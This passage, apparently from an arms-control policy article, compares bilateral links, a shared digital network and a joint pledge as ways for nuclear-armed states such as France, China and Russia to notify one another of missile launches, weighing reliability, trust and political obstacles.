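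| If bad weather delays the launch | Four corrections | One correction | Perhaps no correction |
| Who must trust whom | France and each recipient trust each other and the equipment they share | All five trust the same software and whoever runs it | Recipients trust France to remember and its messengers to deliver |

In every design, the recipients must also believe what France says about the launch and pass the notice to their own radar crews, the step that failed in 1995.

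Separate links require the least trust among countries that dislike each other, since Russia, for example, does not need to know what equipment France shares with China. But sending more messages creates more chances for a mistake. If each message had a 1 percent chance of not arriving, the chance that at least one recipient missed the French notice would be about 4 percent with four recipients and about 8 percent with eight. A shared network with the same failure rate would fail only 1 percent of the time, but every recipient would then miss the notice. If a few separate links were kept as a backup, a recipient with one would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of missing both messages, provided the two systems did not share a fault.

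The harder problem for a network is deciding who builds it. Russian officials would not trust American software to carry a message in a crisis, and American officials would not trust Chinese software. The British-Russian telephone agreement of 1992 offers a partial solution because each side could examine the other's design. Five countries could share the network's code with one another and have each sender sign its messages with a secret digital key. An operator who tampered with the system could then delay or block a French notice but not forge one, and missing receipts would reveal the blockage. A neutral country could run the equipment, as Austria does for the Code. Even so, intelligence agencies would worry about connecting anything to a machine that their rivals also use.

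Political quarrels would affect separate links and a shared network differently. With separate links, when China suspends contact with the United States over Taiwan, only their link goes unused and the other nine are unaffected. In a network, China would have to either ignore only American messages, which the other members would notice, or leave and stop receiving everyone's notices. That might discourage China from suspending contact, but it might equally discourage it from joining, given its close political control of such contacts. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge this difficulty and hope that the briefings would ease it.

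A joint pledge avoids nearly all these problems because it requires building nothing. Leaders can agree on it in an afternoon, as they did in Shenzhen. But it leaves each government to decide whom to tell and how early, as China did before its Pacific tests. A pledge would be more useful if it set a deadline, provided a standard form and named an office in each capital that receives messages day and night. It would then contain most of a notification agreement, and the five states could send the forms over their existing links.

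Extending a network to all nine nuclear-armed states would raise political problems. Other governments would resist giving North Korea a seat that seemed to recognize it as a nuclear power, and Israel would refuse a seat because accepting would seem to acknowledge that it has nuclear weapons. The Hague Code of Conduct avoids both problems because countries join by promising to announce rocket launches, whether or not they have nuclear weapons. It would need a deadline for those announcements and clearer definitions to be of much use in preventing a false alarm.

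The three countries that met in Shenzhen have an easier task because they form only three pairs. Two of those pairs, the United States with Russia and Russia with China, already exchange launch notices, so only the United States and China still need an agreement. If its form were simple enough, Britain and France could adopt it too, without waiting for all five countries to agree on a common network.
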